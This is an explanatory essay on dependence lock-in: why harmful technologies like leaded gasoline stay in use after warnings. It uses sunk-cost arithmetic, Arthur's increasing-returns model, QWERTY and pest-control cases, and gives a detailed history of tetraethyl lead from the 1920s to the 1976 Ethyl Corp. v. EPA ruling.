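# Why harmful technologies stay in use after their harms are known, and whether AI could be locked in the same way

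## What dependence lock-in is and how delay is measured

Several twentieth-century technologies stayed in general use for decades after competent people had warned, with evidence, that they did serious harm. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who worked on poison gases and car exhaust, predicted this delay for leaded gasoline in 1925. He said that lead poisoning from the new fuel would develop very gradually, and that by the time the public and the government noticed, nearly everyone would be using the fuel and "large numbers of cars will have been sold". *A 'Gift of God'?*, Rosner and Markowitz's 1985 history of the controversy, places the remark at a US Public Health Service conference in May 1925. Its notes also cite a newspaper report from April and a letter from January, so he may have been saying it for some months.

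Henderson gave two reasons for delay. The first is that slow poisoning is hard to notice, which stops being an obstacle once somebody has measured it. The second is that the cars are still on the road after everyone has noticed. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, quotes the same prediction without the words about cars, which leaves ignorance as the only reason for delay.

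The clause about cars describes dependence lock-in, in which users, firms or governments keep a technology they know is harmful because leaving it has become expensive or disruptive. This excludes people who keep using a product because they don't know it hurts them, since better information would be enough for them to stop. It also excludes a government that could easily withdraw a product but holds back because the manufacturer has lobbied it. Real delays usually mix all three causes, so it takes some work to determine how much of a given delay dependence explains.

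The mix of reasons for delay also changes over time. When Henderson spoke, leaded gasoline had been on sale for a little over two years, and few engines on the road can have needed it. The cost of giving it up was probably not what persuaded officials to let sales continue. By the late 1930s, according to Needleman and Gee, at least 70 percent of American gasoline contained the additive, and ending sales would have been much more expensive.

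### Four technologies

The additive was tetraethyl lead. Refiners put a few grams in each gallon to stop engine "knock", the premature ignition of the fuel. Without knock, manufacturers could build engines that compressed the fuel more and got more power from it, and treating a gallon cost a penny (Kovarik 2005, *ETHYL*). Exhaust spread the lead through streets and soil. Lead damages the brain and nerves, especially in children, even at levels that cause no obvious symptoms.

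Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that does not burn and conducts heat poorly. Builders, shipyards and brake makers wanted it as cheap protection against fire and heat. People who breathe the dust can develop scarred lungs or cancer, including mesothelioma, which is painful and fatal and appears decades after exposure.

CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) are synthetic chemicals that manufacturers sold from the 1930s as refrigerants, and later for spray cans and foams. Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist behind leaded gasoline, also invented CFCs. They were attractive because they don't catch fire or poison the people who handle them. But they destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Ozone filters out ultraviolet light, so losing it lets more of that light reach the ground, which causes more skin cancer.

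Coal, oil and natural gas supply heat, electricity and power for vehicles and machinery, and they are easy to store and move. Burning them releases carbon dioxide, which warms the climate. Unlike an additive or a refrigerant, they have whole industries built around them, with power stations, pipelines, vehicles and boilers, much of it made to last for decades.

### The vocabulary of leaving

A sunk cost is money or effort already spent that nobody can recover by stopping, such as the price of a non-refundable train ticket. A switching cost is what it takes to move from one technology to another, including new equipment, retraining and disruption. Someone who changes to another make of phone, for example, buys some apps again, replaces the chargers and spends an evening moving photographs. Both kinds of cost make people reluctant to change, but a switching cost can still be avoided by keeping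 the current technology.

The installed base is the equipment, buildings and users already tied to a technology. A town's gas cookers, for example, are part of the installed base of its gas supply, and somebody has to replace or convert each one if the gas stops.

A substitute does the same job well enough at an acceptable price. Whether something qualifies depends on the user. A bicycle can replace the bus for a three-mile commute, but not for a thirty-mile one. Whether lead had a substitute mattered to both sides at the 1925 conference. In the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), Charles Kettering, president of the company that sold the additive, granted that alcohols allow high compression without knock, but said that the great volume of ordinary fuel could not be made to do the same. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, an authority on industrial lead poisoning, replied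 that she was unwilling to believe lead was the only answer and asked the chemists to find another.

Residual use is use that continues after the main phase-out, through exemptions, old equipment or illegal supply. A harmless example is an old filament bulb still in use years after shops stopped selling that type. A phase-out is a planned reduction of use to zero or to a few exempted uses, so some residual use is often part of the plan.

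### The other meaning of "lock-in"

Writers on the long-term future use "lock-in" differently, to mean that one set of values or one ruling group gains control of a society or the whole world and holds it for an extremely long time, perhaps permanently. They often discuss AI because machines could carry out a regime's surveillance and enforcement in place of people, who tire and can change sides.

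Dependence lock-in is more ordinary than the permanent entrenchment of values. It can arise without anyone intending it, and everyone caught in it may want to get out. Societies can escape it, even if doing so is very hard, and have done so before, whereas permanent entrenchment would leave later generations no way out. The two could occur together, for instance if a government came to depend on a system whose owners then used that dependence to keep power, but a hospital that cannot easily replace its software is only in dependence lock-in.

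### Five dates

The length of the delay in withdrawing a harmful technology depends on which dates mark its start and end. There are at least five candidates, but people often state the delay as a single number of years.

| Date | What fixes it | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | The earliest documented warning of the harm by a competent observer with evidence | Rumour, or a warning about some other use of the same substance |
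| Broad scientific acceptance | Most competent researchers agree that the harm is real at the exposures people actually meet | A single persuasive study |
| First binding restriction | A law or order that limits use and that people must obey | A limit or suspension that the manufacturer adopts voluntarily |
| End of main use | Ordinary buyers in a named territory can no longer get the product | The day a phase-out begins |
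| End of residual use | The last exempted, old or illegal use stops | The end of the harm, which can come much later |

Even the first of these takes judgement, because the warning has to concern the use in question. Dioscorides, a physician in Nero's army, wrote in the first century that lead "makes the mind give way", and counting from his warning would give a lag of nineteen hundred years. For lead in gasoline, the earliest candidate is an October 1922 letter from William Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, to the Public Health Service. He reported several very serious poisonings among people making the additive. He also thought it highly probable that lead dust would hang low over busy streets, but this was conjecture, since his evidence came from the factory.

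At the 1925 conference, Henderson estimated that a person breathing city street air for ten hours would take in about half a milligram of lead, if all the lead left the engine. He based this on the carbon monoxide level in the streets and the rough amount of lead that would accompany it in exhaust. An authority he cited held that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. A strict reader might therefore start the delay in 1925 rather than 1922. The three-year difference is tolerable because the whole delay is around sixty years.

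The length of the delay for asbestos also depends on which harm is counted, so any figure should specify the disease. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) dates the first clear and credible warning to 1898, but its asbestos chapter deals separately with warnings about asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), asbestos cancers in general, and mesothelioma. The same report dates the first such warning about CFCs to 1974, but notes that some people think there were important clues earlier.

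Scientific acceptance is harder to date because no single event marks it. Rosner and Markowitz report that most public health professionals at the 1925 conference did not side with Henderson and wanted proof of injury to the public before a ban. A committee of leading scientists then studied 252 workers for seven months, found no good grounds for prohibition, and urged the government to keep investigating, but it did not. According to Needleman and Gee, the additive's makers ran and paid for all studies of it for the next forty years. Independent scientists did not show until the 1960s and 1970s that people were carrying hundreds of times more lead than before the industrial revolution. The firms with the most to lose therefore had a good deal of influence over when acceptance came, and measuring the lag from acceptance leaves out any time that influence gained them.

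A first restriction can come early. New York City banned the sale of leaded gasoline after workers died making the additive in October 1924. Most scientists were not yet persuaded that leaded gasoline was harmful, and it was not yet in wide use. The city allowed sales again more than three years later. The national limit of 1926 would not qualify as a binding restriction, because the Public Health Service only recommended a maximum dose per gallon, and the manufacturer agreed to it.

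The length of the delay also depends on the country. Lead paint shows this better than gasoline does, because countries responded differently to international evidence. Needleman and Gee describe widespread bans in Europe and Australia between 1909 and the 1930s, mostly to protect painters, while the United States banned leaded paint on interior surfaces in 1971. Old paint was still poisoning children in poorer American neighbourhoods long after the US ban.

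According to Kovarik, leaded gasoline was off the American market by 1986 and banned in Europe by 2000. Needleman and Gee report that nearly every country had stopped using it by 2012. They also give a delay of 50 to 70 years from Henderson's warning, but they place the American phase-out in the 1970s, when it was only beginning. The delay after Clark's letter depends on the end date chosen. It is two years to New York City's ban, about 64 to the end of American sales, and about 90 to the near-worldwide end. All three figures are correct, and "the lag" could refer to any of them, so a withdrawal lag here means the time from a stated recognition date to a stated end date.

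Different pairs of start and end dates also suit different purposes. The time from the first credible warning to the end of main use includes delay from all causes, including honest uncertainty. Counting from broad scientific acceptance comes closer to isolating dependence, because ignorance explains little of the delay after that point. It is still an approximation, because lobbying continues after the science is settled.

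### The Late lessons project

Many of these dates come from *Late lessons from early warnings*, two volumes of case histories published by the European Environment Agency, a European Union body that supplies information for environmental policy. For the 2001 volume, the agency asked specialists to take one hazard each, date the early warnings, analyse how people used or failed to use the information, and describe the resulting costs, benefits and lessons. The fourteen cases included asbestos, CFCs and radiation, which was first reported to cause injuries in 1896. An editorial team then drew twelve general lessons from the cases.

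The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added case studies of leaded gasoline, mercury, tobacco smoke and the insecticide DDT. The case studies followed seven common questions, and outside experts reviewed them. Nearly all the cases in the first volume had been "false negatives", in which warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. The second volume therefore opened with a search for "false positives", in which a government regulated as a precaution and the regulation later proved unnecessary, but it found few.

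That is useful, but it does not remove the problem of hindsight. A wrong warning that everyone ignored is neither a false negative nor a false positive, and nobody has much reason to write its history. Readers of the two volumes will probably overestimate how often early warnings are right. The volumes are better evidence of how long delays last once a harm is real than of how seriously to take the next warning. The agency also chose authors who had already studied their cases extensively, many of them from the inside, which makes the accounts more detailed but not necessarily more impartial.

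In its 2001 preface, the agency suggests that delay had more to do with a lack of political will than a lack of trusted information. In the 2013 introduction, it blames the novelty of the problems, poorly evaluated evidence, opposition from the corporate and scientific establishments, and institutions that favour the status quo and the short term. That list doesn't name the cost of abandoning a technology, although what looks like a preference for the status quo could easily reflect that cost. One of the agency's twelve lessons from 2001 comes closer, advising governments to promote diverse and adaptable technologies to keep down the cost of surprises. This advice makes sense only if surprises cost more for a society that has settled on a single technology.

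## Why past investment and wide use make withdrawal costly

Henderson worried in 1925 about the cars people would already own by the time anyone noticed the poisoning. A hypothetical example shows why existing equipment matters so much. A dirty power plant costs 20 per unit of electricity to build and 30 to run, for a total of 50, while a clean plant costs 55 in total. An investor who can ignore the harm builds the dirty plant.

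Suppose the government charges the owner for the harm. Before construction, any charge above 5 makes the clean plant cheaper. After construction, the owner cannot recover the 20 already spent, so the choice is between paying 30 to keep running the dirty plant and 55 to replace it. The charge must now exceed 25 to make replacement cheaper, an increase equal to the sunk cost of 20.

The same arithmetic gives the best course for society, with the harm itself in place of the charge:

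| Harm per unit | New dirty plant (50 + harm) | Existing dirty plant (30 + harm) | Clean plant | Cheapest course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53 | 33 | 55 | Build dirty plants and run them |
| 20 | 70 | 50 | 55 | Build only clean plants, but keep the old one running |
| 40 | 90 | 70 | 55 | Build only clean plants and close the old one |

If the dirty plant does 20 of harm per unit, nobody should have built it, but closing it now would cost society 25 per unit to avoid that 20. If the harm is 40, closing the plant saves society 15 per unit. An owner who pays no charge for the harm keeps running it anyway, because running it costs 30 per unit and replacing its output costs 55.

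A long withdrawal lag does not prove that anybody behaved badly, because some of it may come from running old equipment to the end of its life, which can be the best option left. New construction is harder to excuse. If the harm is 20, every dirty plant built after people recognise the harm is a mistake, and once it is built, the charge needed to stop it rises from 5 to 25.

Puffert's *Path Dependence*, a survey of the economic literature, calls this the most trivial way in which the past binds the present, since it lasts only as long as the equipment. That judgment is fairer for a machine that is merely outdated than for a harmful one, which can do a great deal of damage in thirty years. Owners can also extend a plant's life by overhauling it. If an overhaul costs 8 per unit, a charge above 17 is enough to close the plant just before the overhaul, but once the owner has paid for the work,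 closing it again takes a charge above 25.

Occasionally an accident wipes out past investment. Bush fires in Ghana in 1983 destroyed cocoa plantations, and with them the money that farmers had sunk in the trees. Replanting would have meant paying the high fixed costs again. *Path dependence and implementation strategies for integrated pest management* (Wolff and Recke, 2000) reports that the farmers turned to vegetables for quicker income.

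### The sunk-cost fallacy

Keeping the plant running makes sense, at least for its owner. The 20 already spent doesn't affect the decision, which depends only on costs still to come. The sunk-cost fallacy is the mistake of treating unrecoverable money as a reason to continue. With a charge of 30, the dirty plant would cost 60 to run, compared with 55 for a clean one. An owner who then kept the dirty plant open to avoid wasting the original investment would be committing the fallacy.

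It is hard to tell from outside whether an organisation is continuing a project for good reasons or because of the sunk-cost fallacy, so good evidence about real organisations is scarce. The fallacy is also called the Concorde fallacy, after the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, but Concorde is a poor example of it. The 1962 treaty behind the project had no withdrawal clause, and when the British government wanted to cancel in 1964, it had to consider a legal claim from France.

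Marius Guenzel's *In Too Deep* (2025) offers cleaner evidence, from company takeovers that the buyer pays for in shares. The two sides fix the number of shares when they sign, so chance movements in the stock market before the deal closes raise or lower the final price. Buyers who paid more were less likely to sell the business later, mainly while the chief executive who had bought it was still in office. The fallacy therefore probably slows some withdrawals. New management can correct it, but would not change the plant's figures of 30 and 55.

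### When each user depends on the others

Sunk cost explains why one owner is slow to abandon a technology, but not why some technologies outlast all their original equipment. Puffert points out that no track or rolling stock from the early nineteenth century is still in service, yet over half the world's railway routes use the gauge that George Stephenson took from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle. Railways almost never replace their track and wheels at the same time, so each replacement has to fit the existing equipment. Each line also benefits from using the same gauge as its neighbours.

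That second reason is an example of increasing returns, and the standard model of it comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), two technologies compete for users who arrive one at a time in random order. Each user chooses once and never switches. The payoff is the user's own value for the technology plus *r* times the number of people who have already adopted it.

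Suppose half the users prefer technology A by 2 points, half prefer B by 2 points, and *r* is 0.1. At first each user follows taste, and A's lead over B rises and falls at random. If A ever gets more than 20 users ahead, its larger user base outweighs the preference for B, and everyone chooses A from then on. With enough users, one technology is certain to take over. Arthur's model gives the odds for each, but which one wins depends on the order in which users arrive.

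Users in Arthur's model never reconsider, so to describe withdrawal, the model must let people switch and make each payoff depend on how many people use the technology now. Suppose there are 100 users and *r* is still 0.1. They all value the old technology at 5 and the new one at 8, but 90 of them use the old one. Each user of the old technology gets 5 + 0.1 × 90 = 14, while each user of the new one gets 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 9, so no user of the old technology would switch alone. Yet each person would get 18 if everyone used the new technology, compared with 15 if everyone used the old one.

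A large enough group could start the move to the new technology. With 65 users on the old technology and 35 on the new, both give each user a payoff of 11.5, so if slightly more than 25 people switch together, the rest gain by following. But until the rest follow, the people who switched first have given up a payoff of 14 for one of about 11.5, so each would rather someone else went first.

Here, a charge of 3 on users of the old technology makes nobody switch, but a charge of 5 makes one person switch, which narrows the gap for the next, and eventually everyone leaves. Arthur describes the same kind of threshold for subsidies, where a small one does nothing for the losing technology and a large one drives the dominant technology out. For this reason, Arthur concludes in the published version of *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) that standard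 taxes and subsidies do not easily undo lock-in. A ban with a fixed date might work better than a modest charge, since each user would know that the others are leaving too.

Not every technology has increasing returns. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as engineers run out of good dam sites, and Arthur expected most ways of generating electricity to share the market. Where returns do increase, he thought the most common real case was a technology that people had adopted for good reasons before conditions changed. The discovery of a harm is one such change, but in his model it affects adoption only if the harm makes the technology less valuable to its users. When the harm falls on bystanders, users have no private reason to leave, even if they could all switch together.

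### The typewriter keyboard

The best-known historical case is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) used it to argue that a market can settle on the wrong standard and stay there. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter around 1870 because its type bars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. At the start of the 1880s, there were little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival designs without type bars soon eliminated the jamming, and some had a more sensible layout.

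QWERTY still won, and David gives three reasons. First, touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its teachers built it around Remington's QWERTY machines, so machines and typists now had to match. Second, offices bought the keyboard that typists knew, which gave new typists a reason to learn it, and the whole system got cheaper to use as it spread. Third, a manufacturer could change its keys at little cost, but a trained typist could not easily change her habits. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines began offering QWERTY as an option.

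David also claimed that the loss was large. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists who retrained on August Dvorak's 1932 keyboard recovered the cost within ten days. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in 1990. By Puffert's account, they showed that the Navy experiments were dubious, that better experiments found retraining unprofitable, and that ergonomic studies estimated Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most. Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, estimates it at about 10 percent.

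Puffert, who helped David with the research and has since defended path dependence, accepts that the cost of switching keyboards outweighs the benefit. He also notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's account of how typing lessons made QWERTY dominant. The case is therefore decent evidence that a small early lead can decide which technology a society uses, but weak evidence that the result is expensive.

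### Which degree a recognised harm falls under

*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, by Liebowitz and Margolis, separates three claims that they thought economists were confusing with one another. First-degree path dependence means only that an early choice shapes later ones, without any loss, as when a firm keeps an old plant because running it costs less than the full cost of a new one. In second-degree path dependence, people come to regret the choice, but nobody could have known better when they made it. Third-degree path dependence is a real failure, because people do not take a better course that is known and feasible.

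Continuing to use a technology known to be harmful is a third-degree error only if stopping is known to be worth the cost. If investors built the dirty plant in ignorance and the harm turns out to be 20, the original choice is second-degree, and keeping the plant is now the cheapest course. If the harm is 40, closing the plant is known to be worth its cost, so keeping it open is third-degree. Building another dirty plant after learning of either harm is also a third-degree error, because a cheaper option was available. The timing of the warning therefore matters a great deal in judging later investment. Clark and Henderson warned about leaded gasoline while it was new, so it is hard to describe the investment of the following decades as simple bad luck.

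Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that third-degree cases last. They argue that someone who knows the neglected technology is better can buy the rights to it, subsidise the first users, and recover the money once it is popular. This argument is good when the people who gain are customers, but it is much weaker for pollution, because the maker of a cleaner fuel cannot charge everyone who breathes cleaner air. In their encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) report no empirical support for claims of lock-in to inferior technologies in private markets, but add that less is known outside those markets.

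They also count the effort of getting everyone to agree as a cost of switching. If agreement would cost more than the switch would gain, they don't consider it inefficient to stay with the existing technology. The judgment then depends largely on whether a government could arrange the switch at lower cost than private bargaining, which has to be settled case by case.

### Pest control

Chemical pesticides remained dominant in farming after Rachel Carson made their harms famous in 1962, even though an alternative existed. Under integrated pest management, farmers rely on natural predators, crop rotation and close monitoring, and accept some damage when preventing it would cost more than the lost crop. *Sprayed to Death* (Cowan and Gunby, 1996) explains the continued dominance of chemicals with the theory of increasing returns.

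A farmer who brings in predatory insects soon loses them to pesticide drifting from the neighbours' fields, so biological control often works only if a whole district adopts it. More knowledge has also accumulated about chemical control. Wolff and Recke, citing Cowan and Gunby, put research spending on it at about five times the spending on biological control. Some local lock-ins have broken after a shock, such as the arrival of a new pest or the spread of pesticide resistance, as the theory would predict.

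Chemical pesticides remained dominant. *The Illusion of Integrated Pest Management*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a Consumers Union estimate that farmers practised true integrated pest management on only 4 to 8 percent of American crop acreage, almost three decades after a directive from President Nixon prompted major research on it.

It is less clear how much of this comes from increasing returns. Wolff and Recke list other causes that would produce the same result: farmers do not pay for the damage their pesticides do to others, and chemical companies promote their products heavily, while nobody earns much by promoting a method that anyone can copy. They also assume in their analysis that integrated management is better for farmers and for society. The drifting spray is the strongest part of the case for increasing returns, because it would stop a lone farmer from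 switching even if farmers paid for all the harm their pesticides do and nobody advertised the chemicals.

### Who loses from withdrawal

The economic costs of withdrawal also affect who fights over it. Suppose the dirty plant sells a million units a year, each causing harm of 40, spread evenly over ten million people. If the owner cannot raise prices, replacing the plant costs the owner 25 million a year, while keeping it does each of the ten million people 4 worth of harm a year. The owner therefore has good reason to spend several million on lawyers and lobbyists. Hardly anyone else will give up an afternoon for 4, especially since people who stay at home benefit just as much if the campaign succeeds.

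Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a few parties with a lot at stake organise more easily than many parties with a little at stake each. The plant's workers and the town that depends on their wages are likely to side with the owner.

Investment increases lobbying as well as dependence. A rule requiring clean plants costs the investor 5 per unit before a dirty plant is built and 25 afterwards, so the investor then has five times as much to gain from defeating it. Closing the plant would benefit the public by 40 million and cost the owner 25 million, so the public could in principle buy the owner out. But owners who expect to be bought out have less reason to avoid building another dirty plant.

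Economic and political obstacles together kept Britain's old coal wagons in use. In the early twentieth century the railways carried coal in small, outdated wagons, many of which belonged to the collieries. Puffert reports Scott's estimate that larger, railway-owned wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent. But the savings would have come only after the railways had replaced a large share of the wagons, and regulation required them either to carry the old ones at set rates or to compensate their owners heavily. Ownership rules that had once made sense thus gave the wagon owners nearly a veto over replacement, and the wagons stayed in use until the state nationalised both industries after the Second World War.

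The World Resources Institute's *Breaking Carbon Lock-In through Innovation and Decline* describes how new investment in a technology creates defenders of it. Ontario has added over 9,000 megawatts of gas-fired generating capacity since 2006, much of it with an expected life of 30 years, and its backers now press to keep or expand gas in the province's long-term plans. This is one part of what Gregory Unruh called carbon lock-in. The process can also favour cleaner technology. German solar subsidies created manufacturers and installers who later defended the subsidies against attack.

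By this argument, we should expect delay when harm is spread thinly across many people, but harm is sometimes concentrated. The deaths of a few easily identified workers led New York City to ban leaded gasoline. The far more numerous people who breathed the exhaust had no similarly clear evidence of harm.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a government can change or stop a new technology cheaply, but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, the technology has become part of the economy, and controlling it is slow and expensive.

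The two halves of the dilemma need not be equally severe. The officials who let leaded gasoline stay on sale had warnings, but no proof of injury to the public. Requiring less proof to restrict a product at that stage would have eased the dilemma, but officials would sometimes have restricted products that turned out to be safe.

Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting. He expected people to keep making mistakes about new technologies, and recommended choosing ones that would be quick and cheap to correct. In the plant example, that means looking at how the cost is split between building and running, as well as at the total. A dirty plant that cost 10 to build and 40 to run would be no more expensive over its life than the original, but a charge above 15, instead of 25, would be enough to close it.

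## Leaded gasoline: engines and refineries built around one additive

A refinery could stop adding tetraethyl lead to its gasoline in an afternoon, so the additive itself was very easy to correct, in Collingridge's sense. But everything engineers had designed for leaded gasoline was hard to change.

### Knock, octane and compression

In a gasoline engine, a piston squeezes a mixture of fuel and air, a spark lights it, and the burning gas drives the piston back. The more the piston squeezes the mixture, the more work the engine gets from the same fuel. But squeezing also heats the mixture, and if it gets hot enough, some of it explodes before the flame from the spark reaches it. This explosion, called knock, makes the engine rattle and lose power, and severe knock can wreck the engine.

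A fuel's octane number rates its resistance to knock. Chemists compare the fuel with mixtures of iso-octane, which resists knock well, and heptane, which hardly resists it. An 87-octane gasoline resists knock as well as a mixture containing 87 percent iso-octane. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) notes that an engine designed for high-octane fuel runs poorly on lower-octane fuel.

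Refiners can raise octane, a fuel's resistance to knock, either by rearranging the fuel's molecules, which takes equipment and energy, or by mixing in an additive. Lead was the cheapest choice. Refiners who used it needed less equipment, and carmakers who expected it at every pump could raise the compression of their next models. After some years, refiners lacked the equipment to make high-octane fuel any other way, and motorists owned cars that would knock on lower-octane fuel.

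Some engines also came to rely on lead by accident. Their valves closed against seats of fairly soft metal, and lead in the fuel protected the seats from wear. Protecting these engines became the last technical argument for keeping a little lead in gasoline.

### The alternative that General Motors knew about

General Motors (GM) had been looking for a cure for engine knock since 1916, and on 9 December 1921 its laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, discovered that tetraethyl lead worked. According to Kovarik, other additives also worked, and at least one was technically better. In 1923 Midgley calculated that leaded fuel could take a fifth of the gasoline market at a profit of 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year.

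Fuel containing 10 to 20 percent ethanol (ethyl alcohol) resisted knock as well as leaded gasoline did. Midgley acknowledged in a 1922 engineering paper that other countries used alcohol extensively as a motor fuel, and in an internal memo he called it the fuel of the future. Yet he told the American Chemical Society in April 1925 that lead was the only available material that could stop knock. A month later, a week before the Public Health Service's conference, the Commerce Department reported that two dozen other industrial nations routinely used alcohol blends.

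According to a 1936 DuPont company history, GM expected oil to run short within about 25 years. It developed the additive partly to get high-compression engines into general use, because those engines could switch to alcohol more easily. Lead was supposed to be temporary, but drillers found new oil fields in the late 1920s, and the additive was very profitable.

It is less certain that alcohol could have replaced lead at the same price. The Ford Motor Company wrote to a member of the government's expert committee in 1925 that alcohol reportedly cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to make. At that price, the alcohol in a gallon of blended fuel would have cost 1 to 4 cents and replaced some of the gasoline, while the lead for a gallon cost 1 cent. On those figures the difference was small, but they were hearsay from GM's main competitor. No one established whether distillers could supply the whole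 country. GM sent a researcher to Yale to study making alcohol from plant waste, but withdrew him when the work seemed likely to take many months.

Before leaded gasoline went on sale, scientists at Yale, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote to warn GM of its dangers. So did Charles Kraus, who had worked on the lead compound for years and called it "a creeping and malicious poison". Newell and Rogers say that refiners chose lead because it was cheap and because people were ignorant of its dangers. Their point about ignorance may be true of motorists, but it is not true of GM.

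### The deaths of 1924 and a one-day conference

In October 1924, workers at Standard Oil's new tetraethyl lead plant in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and turn violent. Five died within a week. Men at a DuPont plant in the same state had already nicknamed their plant the "house of butterflies" because poisoned workers tried to brush imaginary insects off their arms. Counts of the dead at the three American plants range from about a dozen to 19. Standard Oil blamed the workers for carelessness, although DuPont engineers who visited Bayway that September had found its precautions "grossly inadequate".

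The deaths forced the government to act, but they also made the danger look like a manufacturing problem that better factories could solve. Nobody had yet tested the effects of breathing much lower concentrations of lead for decades, as the public would.

According to the New York *World*, the Public Health Service had planned four or five days for its May 1925 conference and intended to hear from people who claimed to have safer additives. At the last minute, the conference decided that such claims were outside its scope, and it finished in a day. That left the companies selling lead to testify on whether the country needed it at all. Frank Howard of Standard Oil said the industry did not feel justified in giving up a gift from heaven because of a possible hazard.

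The expert committee that followed also used a test from the laboratory of the Ethyl Corporation, the joint venture of GM, Standard Oil and DuPont that sold the additive. About 70 percent of the lead seemed to stay inside the test engine, whereas Henderson had assumed that all of it came out. Kovarik points out that the engine ran for only 1,000 hours, and engines store lead only temporarily. The committee's estimate of lead in street air was therefore far too low, as independent measurements showed in the 1960s. The members did warn that wider use might create quite different conditions, and one of them, C. E. A. Winslow of Yale, asked for an intensive search for less poisonous additives, which nobody in government pursued.

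### Kehoe's normal lead

Robert Kehoe produced most of the research that the industry paid for over the next forty years. He was a young pathologist at the University of Cincinnati when GM hired him to investigate the deaths at Dayton. He became medical director of the Ethyl Corporation and head of a university laboratory that Ethyl, DuPont and others paid for. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) describes how Kehoe built his case.

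Kehoe measured lead in workers who handled the additive and compared them with workers in the same plant who did not. Both groups had lead in them, and he concluded that it was a normal part of the human body. When critics objected that his comparison group worked in a lead factory, he went to a farming village outside Mexico City and found lead in the villagers too. He also found lead in the dishes they ate from but dismissed it as unimportant.

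He then had volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead, some of them for years, to find the level at which a doctor could detect poisoning. The experiments produced a threshold of 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children. He held that the body could cope with anything less, and that the public was well below that level.

This reasoning put the burden of proof on Kehoe's critics. If lead was natural and harmless below a threshold, finding it in an ordinary child was not proof of harm. A critic would have to find a child with visible symptoms and trace them to gasoline. Hardly anyone outside the industry had the money to look for subtler damage. Henderson had wanted the companies to prove leaded gasoline absolutely safe before selling it to the public. Few new chemicals could meet that standard, but the companies could have afforded the research. Under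 Kehoe's rule, they had little reason to pay for studies that might find harm.

### Patterson's natural lead

Kehoe's argument depended on his comparison groups being free of industrial lead. Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, showed that they could not have been. He was trying to calculate the Earth's age from the lead that uranium leaves as it decays, but stray lead from the air, the water, his chemicals and his own hair contaminated his samples. He could measure small amounts of lead reliably only after he built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water, where staff wore gowns and masks.

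Patterson looked for material that industry had not reached. He measured lead in ancient mummies buried in sand, in tuna from deep in the Pacific, and in Greenland ice, which he could date layer by layer. He concluded that modern people carried about 100 times as much lead as their distant ancestors. The level Kehoe called "normal" was only typical of people exposed to lead, since both the Mexican farmers and the factory workers had been exposed, and the laboratories that tested them had added more lead to the samples.

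A medical journal asked Kehoe to review Patterson's paper before it appeared in 1965. He recommended publication so that readers could see how wrong Patterson was. He also argued that people seemed able to adapt to the lead around them. Patterson replied that a few thousand years is far too short for the human body to have evolved a defence.

Kehoe and Patterson both testified before a Senate subcommittee in 1966. Kehoe said that lead in Cincinnati's air had fallen since the war, despite the growth in traffic, because the city was burning better coal. Needleman says that the early samples came disproportionately from industrial sites, which alone could explain the fall. Patterson pointed to government measurements showing that lead in the city's air had risen.

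Needleman took part in the later disputes over lead and greatly admired Patterson, so he is not a neutral witness to Kehoe's character, but the flaw in the comparison groups is clear regardless of who describes it. Patterson showed that modern lead levels were unnatural and that nobody could assume they were safe just because they were common, but he had not shown that they were making people ill. Stronger evidence of harm came in the 1970s, when Needleman and colleagues collected teeth from 2,500 schoolchildren and found that those with more lead in their teeth did worse at school, after allowing for social background.

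Official opinion also changed slowly. A 1972 National Academy of Sciences report, written partly by industry employees, found no evidence that low levels of lead were harmful. The Academy did not appoint Patterson to the committee for that report, but he served on the one that reported in 1980. By then the United States had been moving away from leaded gasoline for several years, mostly for a reason other than lead's toxicity.

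### How the United States withdrew

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel. GM proposed to meet the target with a catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust that uses platinum to turn these gases into less harmful ones. Lead ruins the platinum, so GM now needed unleaded gasoline. The company had introduced leaded gasoline, but it had sold its share of the Ethyl Corporation in 1962.

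The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required unleaded fuel in cars with catalytic converters, which arrived with the 1975 models. It also required gasoline retailers to sell unleaded fuel and carmakers to fit filler openings too small for the nozzles of leaded pumps. Drivers would not have bought cars that needed unleaded fuel if no station sold it, and few stations would have installed pumps for cars that did not exist, so the rules introduced the cars and the fuel together. Owners of older cars could keep using leaded gasoline, and the number of cars that used it fell as they scrapped them.

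A separate EPA rule of December 1973 limited lead in all gasoline to protect health. It was meant to cut the average from 2.2 grams per gallon to 1.7 in 1975 and 0.5 in 1979. The Ethyl Corporation sued, and in 1974 a three-judge panel of a federal appeals court struck the limits down as arbitrary. The full court restored them in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), holding that Congress had meant the law to be precautionary, so the agency could act without proof of actual harm. Henderson had asked for something close to this half a century earlier, though according to Kovarik, none of the lawyers knew about the earlier debate.

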